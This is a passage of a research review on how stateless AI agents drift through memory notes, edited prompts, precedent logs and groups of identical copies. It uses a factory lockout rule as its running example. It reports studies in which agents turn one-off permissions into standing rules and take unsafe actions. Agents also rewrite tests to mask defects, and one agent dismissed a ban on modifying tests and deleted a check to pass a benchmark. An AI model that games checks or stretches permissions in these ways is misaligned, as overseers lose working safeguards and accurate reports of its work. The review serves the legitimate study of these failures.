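that is, if the memory covers any situation the session didn't justify. It overgeneralizes in reading if it acts on the memory in a situation outside both sets. If clean-ups are 90% of an agent's work and its note leaves out "for clean-ups", an agent that follows the note to the letter goes wrong on the other 10%.

Errors in writing the notes were very common. A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 notes broader than the instructions behind them, by an average of two levels on a five-level scale. The scale ran from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. When users said only "you should prioritize speed here", 32 of 575 notes limited the request to the current task.

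Having somebody review the notes and delete the sweeping ones would probably help less than expected. Notes in the lower three levels still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its narrower notes still made it less careful.

To isolate errors in reading, Liang and colleagues gave some agents the raw transcript of the chore, which can't be broader than what happened. With transcripts, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about a third of the episodes in which it should have asked the user, compared with about 80% with notes. Opus 4.8 did equally badly with either, at around 15%. So reading alone accounts for a good part of the problem, and in most models writing adds to it. (The split is not exact, since a note is also shorter and more prominent than a transcript.)

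*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) found the same two errors in the settings agents choose for software tools. The memories describe a user's private life, but the tasks are professional. In one case, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent picks "quick" over "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalog. Across eight models, 38% to 83% of the critical settings switched to a worse value when the memories showed such a trait, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. These were errors in reading the memories, because the agents could see that they were about novels or holidays. Three widely used memory programs added errors in writing them, often dropping the private context and storing the trait as a general directive.

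These rates are a worst case, because Dabas and colleagues had a model revise each scenario over four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. When they gave scenarios memories written for other scenarios, with no wording in common, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the effect but GPT-5.4 only 41%. They supplied all the memories, so their "drift" is a difference between two sets of memories rather than a change over time. But a small fraction of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect, which suggests that as a memory store grew, behavior would change soon after the first relevant entry arrived and later entries would add little.

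A note can also pass on an outlook without stating it as a rule. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) told agents they were "Worker C" on a team that summarized documents. The manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents, but rejected the others' adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong. Afterwards the second group expressed slightly less faith in the social system, a shift of 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote a brief note for a future instance of themselves, and fresh agents read it before doing the easy version of the job. Those who read notes from agents whose work had been repeatedly rejected expressed more radical views on average, although the notes rarely mentioned politics.

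Hall and Nguyen call the follow-up preliminary, and some of the agents showed signs of knowing they were in an experiment. Hall and Nguyen also measured survey answers, so nobody knows whether such an agent would treat a safety rule differently. Still, those notes contained almost no political claims for a reviewer to delete.

### One session or fifteen

All of this could happen after a single note, which would make it a step change rather than gradual drift. Liang and colleagues varied the number of earlier sessions in only one experiment, on software tests. A test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. If somebody changes the code on purpose and forgets the test, the test is stale, and the right repair is to update it. The agents made as many as fifteen such repairs, one per session. They couldn't edit the code. After each repair, they could revise a note that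 the agent in the next session read.

The agent then faced 50 cases that looked like the earlier ones, but this time the test was right and the code was broken. For example, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. A careful agent would leave the failing test alone and report the problem. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent instead changed the test so that it no longer detected the defect, which Liang and colleagues call masking.

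| Model | No memory | 1 session | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 15 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

Sonnet 5 drifted about two thirds of the way to its final level in one session and nearly all the way within five. This corresponds to a $\lambda$ of roughly a third in the equation for drift that levels off. Opus 4.7 had not changed after one session, but masked most defects after five. Nobody measured the sessions in between, so the change may have been spread over several sessions or happened in one.

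A fresh agent making the fifth repair with an empty memory file is in the same position as an agent making the first, apart from the particular repair. So Opus 4.7's rise from 10.5% with one session to 69.8% with five must come mostly from what earlier sessions passed on, as gradual drift requires.

The smaller changes in the table are weaker evidence because each rate after a repair session comes from only six notes. If each note led the agent to mask either nearly every defect or nearly none, a single note would change a rate by 17 percentage points, and one or two notes would account for Opus 4.8's fall from 41% to 18%. The average could also rise smoothly even if each chain of notes jumped only once, as happens with rules lost in compaction.

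Repetition by itself does not explain the change. The full transcripts of ten repairs contained more repetition than a short note, yet Sonnet 5 masked 0.8% of defects after reading the transcripts and 82% after reading the note. Only Sonnet 4.6 got clearly worse with transcripts, reaching 45%. In the other models, the change depended on the rule that the agent had drawn from the repairs, such as "fix the test to match the code". This is mildly encouraging for an office, since a log of individual cases may do less harm than a summary of what they have in common.

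Liang and colleagues also tried the ten-session notes on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The prompt told agents not to modify the tests. Notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. In one run, Sonnet 5 failed twice, counted ten similar cases in its notes, dismissed the ban on modifying tests as boilerplate and deleted the contradictory check. An agent without memory can't become habituated as people do, but a count of past cases in its notes seems to have a similar effect.

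Fable 5, the strongest model, barely changed on this benchmark, going from 18% to 19%. This is partly because the scoring counts any run that hits the 300-message limit as honest. Among runs that finished, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%, although memory also affects which runs finish. Scoring also lowers its masking rate with ten-session notes, because a safety filter ended 39% of those sessions and they count as not masking. Excluding them raises the rate from 5.3% to 8.7%.

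A larger difference between this experiment and the O-ring reviews is that every repair in the notes was correct. The agents hid defects only in the final episodes, and nothing from those episodes entered any note. The table therefore shows agents extending a sound habit to cases where it doesn't belong, but it can't show that one exception makes the next one easier.

### Memories that feed on themselves

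An agent's own mistakes carry into later sessions only if they go back into its memory. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) set this up in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. For each task, the harness shows the agent the most similar earlier tasks, with its outputs, as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new output resembled the stored output, which Xiong and colleagues call experience following. If the stored output is wrong, the agent tends to copy the error, and once the harness stores the copy, the agent can copy it again in later tasks.

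In one study, three agents, mostly using the small model GPT-4o-mini, each worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks in a row. One agent planned routes for a self-driving car. With a fixed memory of 180 correct examples, it succeeded 40.5% of the time. This fell to 32.5% when the harness stored everything the agent did, and rose to 50.9% when it stored only outputs that closely matched the correct answer. A second agent, which answered questions about hospital records, succeeded 16.9% of the time with a fixed memory, 13.0% when everything was stored, and 38.9% when only close matches were stored. For the third agent, which classified attacks on computer networks, the choice of what to store made little difference.

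To trace the copying, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples, but with the correct routes in place of its own. The agent did worse with its own routes from the start, and when the harness stored everything, the gap widened during the run, as expected from a feedback loop. This is probably the best evidence that a frozen agent can get gradually worse by reading its own past outputs.

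The decline still has a more modest explanation. The memory began with only correct examples, and by the end about nine in ten records were the agent's own. The agent would have retrieved wrong examples more and more often even if no error had ever produced another, and the decline would then stop once its own records had crowded out the original ones. Such curves also need careful reading, because performance dropped within 500 tasks even when they added errors to the starting memory and then kept it fixed. The agent's answers can't feed back into a fixed memory, so that drop may come from the order of the tasks or the way the curve averages them.

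The improvement under strict selection depended on somebody knowing the right answer to each task. When a language model judged what to keep, the hospital agent improved to 31.4% but the driving agent fell to 37.0%, below its score with fixed memory. An office that approves a risky adjustment and sees no injury has much weaker evidence than either method of selection, and would probably store the approval as a success.

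In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested agents that store skills, which are short written instructions for later tasks. A frozen Claude Opus 4.7 worked on 60 hard programming tasks for 100 rounds, wrote skills after repeated failures, and dropped skills with a poor record. Its success rate on a fixed set of 40 test tasks, which it attempted every round, rose from 26% to 58%. When the harness kept writing skills but never showed them to the model, the success rate rose by 0.2 percentage points.

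The two versions match the two main positions on drift fairly closely. Without the skills in its context, the agent stayed where it was for 100 rounds. With them it changed a great deal, although its weights were the same throughout. The average over the first ten rounds was no higher than the starting rate, so the change took time and one lucky skill at the outset can't explain it. In this case the agent built up competence, and its grader had the right answers.

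The evidence for the failure in the title is thinner. Zhang and colleagues say that a library has drifted if the agent does worse with it than without any skills. This definition includes a library that is harmful from the first day but excludes one that slowly loses most of its benefit. They attribute the problem to unlimited growth, but they didn't test a library without a size limit. Doubling the cap from 50 to 100 skills left the average gain about the same and made it less predictable. The only decline they found was in a version that discarded skills too hastily, and it was 1.9 points, less than the 2.5 points that one of the 40 test tasks is worth. They also cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which skills written by models brought no gain and skills curated by people brought a gain of 16.2 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey, instead reports a loss of 1.3 points for the model-written skills.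 Either result suggests that such skills often fail to help, but neither measures a decline over time.

*SkillFlow* (2026) reports that once an agent has stored a wrong skill, it often repeats the error in later tasks. In *SKILL-KD* (2026), agents kept editing a rule for reading numbers from documents. They first changed it to favor keeping units, because of answers like "10 mg", then to favor dropping units that the question already stated, and later changed it again for currencies.

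This resembles an office that measures each request against its latest precedent. But the documents pushed the rule in different directions, so it changed without a steady trend, whereas crews who want to save time would only push for a looser lockout rule.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) claims a long decline in adherence to working rules, from 94% in the first ten sessions to 61% in sessions 180 to 200. This would be the most relevant result if it held up, but it comes from a company's own records, and the tasks, rules and stored text may all have changed over that period. Liu takes the decline as a sign that disorder must grow in any system with enough of certain common properties. That is hard to reconcile with the agents that improved over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

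### The chain nobody has run

A skeptic can point out that no one has yet shown an agent relaxing a safety rule bit by bit because of exceptions it granted earlier. Liang and colleagues measured unsafe actions, but only after one hand-over or a series of scripted repairs. Xiong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues ran long chains, but they measured whether the answers were right. Liang and colleagues also say that they deliberately chose tasks outside the scope of each memory, so their rates don't show how often memories lead to unsafe actions in ordinary use. On this reading, notes change behavior in single steps rather than gradually, and somebody can undo a change by deleting the note.

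Notes could broaden from session to session, since an agent that reads a note two levels too broad may act on it and then write a broader one. But the audit's scale has only five levels, and the typical note was already at the fourth, so at that pace the wording would reach the top at the next hand-over. The next agent might also copy the note unchanged. Griffiths, a co-author of *The Memory Trap*, proved with Kalish that a chain of learners settles on what its members favored from the start. If something like that theorem holds here, the notes would settle within a few sessions on the wording the model prefers, which for the Claude models seems to be a standing rule. The office would then become laxer in its first week and stay that way, rather than becoming gradually laxer over twelve months.

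That guess applies a scale made for one note to a chain of notes. To test it, researchers would need to run many sessions in which each agent reads the note, decides realistic requests and rewrites the note for the next agent. After every session, they would send the same test requests to fresh agents with copies of the current note, much as *ContextEcho* tested copies of a session. Zhang and colleagues already test this way for programming, so the main change would be to use test requests about a safety rule.

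Six chains would be far too few. If half the notes made agents lax and half didn't, the average over six notes would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 5 for a hundred notes. A hundred chains of fifty sessions, with twenty test requests after each session, would require 100,000 test episodes. That is about eight times the number used for the table of repair sessions, which is large but feasible.

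As in the test proposed for long sessions, researchers should also run chains in which the harness changes recorded approvals to refusals. Here it would do so before each agent rewrites its note. If approvals rose only in the ordinary chains, earlier exceptions would be leading to later ones, much as they did at NASA. If approvals rose in both kinds of chain, that would mean rewriting the notes is enough to weaken the rule, whatever the agents decide.

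## Do edited prompts and precedent documents add up, and does a reset undo them?

An office's prompt repeats the lockout rule at the start of every session, but prompts change, just as agents' notes do. People edit prompts after complaints, and some agents can edit their own instruction files.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes one such patch. A trial team ran an agent that helped people reflect on their careers. The team first prompted it to collect at least fifteen responses per session and to offer suggestions. Participants found the agent repetitive, so the team wrote a looser prompt that limited replies to one or two sentences and told the agent not to agree with everything. The team kept the safety scripts, including fixed wording for participants who mention self-harm. The model stayed the same, but a new group of participants used the second version, so differences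 in the agent's behavior may come from the participants as much as from the prompt.

The programming agent Claude Code reads standing instructions that people write in a file called CLAUDE.md, and it can also keep its own notes about corrections and preferences. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, warns that if a harness stores both kinds of text without clearly distinguishing them, the agent's inferences can gain too much authority. Such files can also change quickly. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counts 707 edits to text files by three agents over 22 days, or about 32 a day. Few supervisors would read that many edits closely or reread the whole file after each one.

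### Judging each edit against the last

Suppose the office's first prompt tells the agent to "refuse every request to skip the lock". After complaints about a two-minute job, a manager adds "unless the job takes under two minutes and a supervisor agrees". The night shift has no supervisor, so the next editor lets a senior fitter agree instead. Later somebody replaces "under two minutes" with "short", because crews keep arguing about how long jobs take. Each editor checks only whether the new wording is better than the current one. A manager who saw the first and last versions side by side might well reject the last.

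Each of these edits is a step change, but together they amount to drift because each one builds on the wording the previous one left and would make little sense without it. Complaints also tend to push the edits toward approval. A crew whose request the agent refuses will complain that afternoon, while a crew whose request it wrongly approves has no reason to, and injuries that would reveal the mistake are rare.

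Testing every new prompt doesn't help much if the office compares it only with the previous one. Suppose the office tests each version on 200 risky requests, the first version approves 10%, and each edit adds two percentage points. Two tests of the same prompt would typically differ by about three points by chance, so most edits will seem to have no effect. After twelve edits the approval rate is 34%, which is 24 points above the first version and about six times the standard error of that difference. Even after four edits, the expected gap of eight points from the first version would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

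Chakraborty, Srivastava and Nandu prove a related limit for agents under social pressure in *Selective Rigidity*. An agent needs to accept honest corrections and resist attempts to talk it out of its role, but both reach it in the same way. They show that a gate that looks only at the agent's current output can't score above about one quarter on their measure of doing both. A simple case suggests where this figure could come from. If a gate can't tell good changes from bad ones and accepts each with probability $p$, its rate of accepting good changes times its rate of rejecting bad ones is $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds one quarter. The theorem doesn't cover managers who review prompts, but a manager who sees only the latest version has a similar problem.

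The obvious remedy is to keep the first approved prompt and compare every later version with it. If the first prompt was bad, though, improvements will count as drift. The office can still choose a later version as its new baseline, as long as somebody reads the whole prompt first.

### Restoring the prompt but keeping the memory

An office that finds its prompt has drifted can put the old one back. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether this restores the old behavior when the agent keeps the memories it gathered in the meantime.

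The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its original prompt described it as careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, and the edited prompt as concise and decisive, with few caveats. While the edited prompt was in force, the agent received messages saying that the team valued speed over completeness, and it decided which of these exchanges to store. Tallam then gave it five tasks, such as advising on an unusual payment just below the threshold for a manual check. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 for how strongly it showed the character described in the edited prompt, and for how well it matched the prompt then in force.

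| Prompt | Memory | Edited character | Match with current prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Gathered under edited prompt | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Gathered under edited prompt | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the first score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of them remained after Tallam restored the prompt:

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

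Tallam reports that about two thirds of the shift survives after the original prompt is restored, and calls the general pattern a ratchet. An edit shapes what the agent stores, and the stored text keeps shaping its behavior after the edit is gone. On this account, restoring a prompt undoes less of the shift the longer an office waits.

The experiment supports only part of this account. It shows that a restored prompt can fail to outweigh a conflicting memory, much as one sentence in a note outweighed the prompt in the experiments by Liang and colleagues. It doesn't show that the edit had a lasting effect. The messages in the memory phase were requests for speed, and an agent with an unedited prompt might also have scored 5.4 after receiving them. Tallam didn't test such an agent, so the 68% may measure how much the agent deferred to its users, with the edit contributing little or nothing.

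The study is also very small. Its averages are consistent with a single answer per task, in which case changing one score by one point would move the surviving share by four percentage points. One odd score can't explain the gap between 2.0 and 5.4, because at least three of the five answers would have to differ. But the study used one model, one judge from the same company and tasks that Tallam wrote by hand, and Tallam calls the result preliminary.

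Tallam then ran a pilot with two small models, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten tasks with three random seeds. Instead of using a judge, the pilot measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave under the original prompt with no memory. One of its two measures was embedding distance, which compares numerical representations of the texts' meanings. With the original prompt restored and the memory kept, the average distance was 0.149 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.145 for Haiku. With both the edited prompt and the memory, it was 0.196 and 0.184. Tallam also divided the first distance by the second for each answer, and these ratios averaged 0.78 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.80 for Haiku.

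These ratios measure something different from the 68%, so they don't replicate it. The pilot's memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers that Tallam prepared in advance. It would have been the same if nobody had edited the prompt, so it can't carry any effect of the edit. The pilot shows that adding 50 unrelated questions and answers changes a model's responses. They also shortened the responses, even with the original prompt, from about 1,580 characters to 575 for gpt-4o-mini. Tallam acknowledges that any change in the context might have produced similar distances.

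The May 2026 version of *Layered Mutability* describes a larger experiment meant to settle this, with 2,700 answers from three models. Its factorial design tests every model on every kind of task under every condition. One new condition restores the prompt and also clears the memory, and another replaces the memory with meaningless filler of the same length. That version reports no results from the experiment, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the first finding.

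Part of the experiment's outcome is certain in advance. An agent with the original prompt and an empty memory receives exactly the same input as the control, so its answers can differ only by chance. Tallam points this out and plans instead to divide the drift with the memory kept by the drift with the memory cleared. But the second number will be close to zero, so almost any text in the memory could produce a huge ratio. The comparison with filler will be more informative. But none of the six conditions includes a memory that an agent built up under the original prompt, which is the most important condition for testing the claim about a ratchet.

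### How strongly a precedent binds

Unlike a prompt, a precedent document such as the office's log of earlier decisions changes whenever an agent decides a case, even if nobody edits it. How far it could shift the office's decisions depends partly on how closely a model follows precedent.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tried on 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but the judges had done the opposite. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a press report, GPT-4o stuck to the law in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%.

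Posner and Saran also tried to make the model decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, according to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They consider this rigidity a weakness, since experienced judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. For an office with a safety rule, it could be an advantage, because a crew's sympathetic story would not win them an exception.

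The same rigidity would be harmful if the precedents were lenient. In the equation for drift that levels off, the result suggests a large weight on the record and a small one on instructions to decide differently, but it doesn't show which way the record would move. The precedent came from the earlier experiment that Posner and Saran repeated, so the model never had to follow a decision of its own. They also used only one case and a model that much stronger ones have since replaced.

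Judges can limit how their decisions affect later cases. In an *ABI Journal* conversation with Rapoport, a law professor, the bankruptcy judge Norton says that if a decision might set a bad precedent, she would still follow the law, but would probably rule from the bench instead of issuing a written opinion, or add a footnote saying she doesn't like the result. An agent has no such choice if its harness logs every approval in the same format. The two-minute adjustment that an agent allowed because a child was trapped would appear in the file like any other, and a later agent might see only that the office allows two-minute adjustments.

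### How one decision makes the next easier

Legal scholars have long studied this problem. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) examines how a first decision that seems acceptable can make a second, less acceptable one more likely. For instance, a city that installs street cameras only to watch live traffic has already paid most of the cost of recording everybody later. People may also assume that something is right because it is legal, and they tend to ignore changes that are small enough. Many of these mechanisms have little to do with reasoning by analogy, according to *Slippery Slope June*, a post on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy.

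Some of them could work on stateless agents. A bypass switch that one agent approved makes the next unsafe adjustment easier, whatever the next agent thinks of it. An agent may also read forty approvals in a file as evidence that the office considers such jobs safe. But tolerance for small changes requires somebody to compare the new rule with the last one. That would usually be a manager who reviews edits, though an agent could do it if the harness showed it the current rule and asked it to approve a small change.

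The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives an example from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993, during a dispute over minors' access to cigarette machines, a health official said there was no slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. The official's commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The sequence fits a slippery slope but doesn't prove one, because attitudes to smoking were changing across the country and the ban might have come anyway. The third test for gradual drift, whether later changes depend on earlier ones, is as hard to apply to towns as to agents.

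*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, which discusses Volokh's work, emphasizes that legal decisions usually need a justification, and that a slippery slope works first through those justifications. So it matters what an office writes in its file. "Approved, press 4, belt stopped" covers very little beyond that job. "Approved because the job was short" gives the next agent a reason that applies to every short job in the plant. Leaving out the reason isn't clearly safer, though, because the next agent then has to guess it and may guess too broadly.

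### Fixed judges and moving law

A body of precedents does not have to get worse. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models appellate judges who have fixed biases, for example toward one type of party, and who can distinguish a precedent if they put in extra effort. A judge who distinguishes a precedent leaves it standing but holds that the new case differs in some relevant fact, and the rule then depends on that fact. The law changes even though the judges' preferences don't, because each decision alters the rule that the next judge starts from. A frozen model working from a growing file of precedents has the same structure.

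Their central result, which they call the Cardozo theorem after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, is that this process improves the law on average even when every judge follows a personal agenda. Different judges' biases cancel out, and the rule becomes more precise as it takes in more facts. In the office, a rule based only on how long a job takes might later also depend on whether the belt has stopped and whether the guard is in place. An agent that adds the belt condition may set the limit too high or too low, but the file now separates dangerous jobs from safe ones that it used to treat alike.

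In a companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer find that when courts replace old rules with new ones, the rules are unstable and rarely converge to efficient ones. If an office's agents replaced a two-minute limit with a five-minute one, and then with a three-minute one, they would have learned nothing about which jobs are dangerous. This is a reason to let agents add conditions to a precedent while keeping the old one in the file.

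The more hopeful result depends on judges who disagree. Suppose ten judges each set a time limit that is wrong by about three minutes, some too long and some too short. If their errors are independent, the average will be wrong by only about one minute. But if ten copies of one model all allow three minutes too many, their average will also be three minutes too long. Their file might become more precise while remaining too lenient. A model may also have less reason to distinguish precedents written by copies of itself, since it tends to agree with them.

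### What a full reset has to cover

A reset returns the prompt, the memory or both to an earlier, approved version. If the weights and serving software haven't changed, returning all the text an agent reads to the first version restores its first behavior, but it is difficult to return all of it.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that carry information across tasks, argues that memory is only one part of what persists. It also lists task lists, permissions, login credentials, standing commitments, records of where information came from, information shared with others, and the conditions that trigger future actions. After an office clears its log and restores its prompt, the agent could still have standing permission to release locks on press 4, or an action scheduled for next Tuesday because of an approval that no longer appears anywhere.

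*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) divides a persistent agent into its identity, its private memory and a versioned body, which contains the prompts, code, tools, policies and tests. Including the tests is sensible because, if engineers have updated the office's tests over the year to accept short adjustments, a properly restored agent will fail them, and somebody may change the prompt back to the lenient version so that it passes.

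Deleted text can also survive in copies. If a harness has summarized a log entry and an agent has copied the summary into a note, removing the entry leaves its content in two other places. Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose a score for how much deleted information can still be recovered from an agent's memory, in a study posted on the software company Workday's site. They are mainly concerned with privacy, but an office that wanted to withdraw a precedent would need the same check.

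Even a complete reset removes only the drift that has accumulated so far. The crews will send the same requests and make the same complaints, so it can start again at its old speed. Frequent resets can keep the drift small. In the made-up log that raised an agent's expected approval rate from 10% to about 27% over a hundred requests, clearing the log after every 25 requests would keep the expected rate below 13%.

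A reset also deletes everything useful in the stored text. *Always-On Agents* notes that an agent's competence and its liabilities both compound in the same stored state. A full reset of the programming agent that Zhang and colleagues tested would delete the skills that more than doubled its success rate. An office's agent might lose its notes about which breaker feeds which machine, and a crew could get hurt as a result.

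A selective reset is meant to keep the breakers and delete the exceptions. The distinction in *Agent memory* suggests this is easier if the harness has always recorded who wrote each line and whether anybody approved it. But some entries act as both. For example, "Fix the test to match the code" was good advice for the repairs that produced it but harmful when the code was broken.

Because the agent is stateless, the office can also measure the effect of each entry by sending the same requests with and without it. Testing a file of 200 entries, with 200 answers per entry, would take 40,000 answers. This would still miss entries that matter only in combination, such as forty approvals where removing any one makes no difference.

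### The missing experiment on precedent files

Researchers have measured how a model follows a precedent they supplied, and how well a restored prompt works when the agent's memory is full of requests for speed. Nobody seems to have let agents build a precedent file from their own decisions about a safety rule and then tested whether restoring the prompt is enough to undo any drift.

The audit in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) offers a good way to take the measurements. Each trial is a fresh session with one question, and the prompt and tools never change. For a given question, the search tool returns the same ten articles in every condition. Only the memory text differs between conditions, and the agent can't edit it. Any systematic difference between conditions must therefore come from that text.

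To test the effect of precedents, researchers could run a hundred simulated offices that start with the same strict prompt and receive the same requests. They would loosen the prompt in half of the offices for the middle third of the run. Agents in every office would record their decisions and reasons in a file. At the end, the researchers would restore the strict prompt everywhere and give fresh agents copies of each file along with twenty test requests. The offices whose prompt never changed would be the control that Tallam's experiment lacked.

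This takes 2,000 test answers. If the approval rates of offices in the same group differed by about ten points, a ten-point difference between the two groups would still stand out. Higher approval in the offices with the loosened prompt would mean that an edit can keep affecting decisions after it is removed, through the precedents it produced, and managers would have to review those precedents as well as the prompt. If the two groups approved equally often but both had become more lenient than agents with an empty file, the file would be causing drift even without the edits.

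## Do groups of identical agents drift together?

A busy office will run many copies of its agent at once. The copies have the same weights and prompt, and they may also read the same precedent file, pass notes to each other or check each other's decisions. They could drift together in two ways. Each copy might independently drift in the same direction, because the same weights respond alike to the same kind of history. Or one copy's mistake might reach the others through something they all read. Isolating the copies would stop mistakes from spreading, but it wouldn't stop them from drifting independently.

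### Conventions in groups of models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. Software repeatedly picked two copies at random, and each copy chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and no letter was worth more than another. Each copy's prompt listed its last five turns but never mentioned a group.

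With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of up to 200 copies also reached agreement. The weights and rules stayed the same, use of one letter grew until the whole group used it, and each choice depended on earlier partners' choices. The change therefore passes the three tests for gradual drift, although it is fast and stops once all the copies agree.

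The winning letter was less expected. In a version with only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with an empty history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not a detectable preference over 10,000 tries. Groups of these copies still favored M because of how each copy reacts to a short history. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third turn, the overall probability of M had reached 56%. After that, copies encountered M more often, so they chose it more often.

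Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge even when individuals have none. The individuals show no bias when their history is empty, but the lopsided reaction was in the weights from the start, and anyone could find it by testing a single copy with the right histories. In the office, an audit that sends requests to an agent with an empty file might likewise miss a leaning toward approval that appears once the agent reads other agents' decisions.

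A follow-up by some of the same researchers shows this especially clearly, because its agents are literally fixed policies. With two words to choose from and a memory of five turns, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured the model's probabilities for each history, stored them in a table and ran the games from the table. For very large groups they also track the share of agents that have each possible memory. If $w_c$ is the share with memory $c$, then

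$$\text{rate of change of } w_c = \sum_{a,b} T_{ab}^{\,c}\, w_a w_b \; - \; w_c,$$

where $T_{ab}^{\,c}$ is the probability that an agent with memory $a$ ends up with memory $c$ after meeting one with memory $b$. The sum counts agents that arrive at memory $c$, and the last term counts those that leave it. The weights fix every $T_{ab}^{\,c}$ in advance. Only the shares change, and they are enough to carry the group from an even split to full agreement.

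Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. Copies of GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups chose "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. Some groups reversed their members' preference. A single copy of Llama 3.1 favored "straight" over "gay", while groups of six or more tended toward "gay". The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. This suggests that a large group of identical agents might be quite predictable, since chance differences average out and the bias from the model's weights remains.

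### Whether the models were only playing a familiar game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. They argue that once a word has produced a match, the simulation's rules make further matches on it more likely, so agreement is unsurprising. They also suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of such games. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the word, but fewer predicted how the game would end.

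Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked gave answers indicating that it had a single opponent. Players who stuck with their first successful letter would also make group agreement harder, because different pairs would succeed with different letters. Their best evidence is that groups of Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned a convention everyone already followed and switched to the one the model favors. A model only following the textbook strategy would have kept the existing convention.

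This dispute matters less for whether agents drift than for how far the result extends. A model that copies its partners because it has read about coordination games still changes its behavior when they change theirs. But it may copy them in a game it recognizes and behave differently when a crew asks to skip a lock.

In the naming game, the agents' only goal is to match and every letter is equally good, whereas office agents have a written rule to follow and may gain nothing by agreeing with each other. None of these experiments gave the agents a rule that conflicted with the emerging convention, so the results don't show how reliably agents would follow a prompt when the two conflict.

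The experiments do show that some conventions are much easier to overturn than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter, to find out how many it took to overturn an established convention. Depending on the model and the letter, it took anywhere from 2% of the group (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%. An office that starts with a file full of strict decisions could therefore be very stable or very fragile, and you couldn't tell which from its record of agreement so far.

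### Texts copied down a chain

Agents that pass notes along form a chain rather than a group that meets at random. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text written by a person, passed its output to a fresh copy, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models and 20 starting texts, with five chains for each text. The three instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, and to continue it. At every step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

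They then looked for attractors, meaning values toward which texts move wherever they start. For each model, task and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}.$$

If $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain would bring texts closer and closer to $I/(1-s)$, which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is $1-s$. With made-up values of $I = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$, the position is 0.5 and the strength is 0.8. A text that starts at 0.9 would be at 0.58 after one chain of 50 steps and at about 0.52 after two chains.

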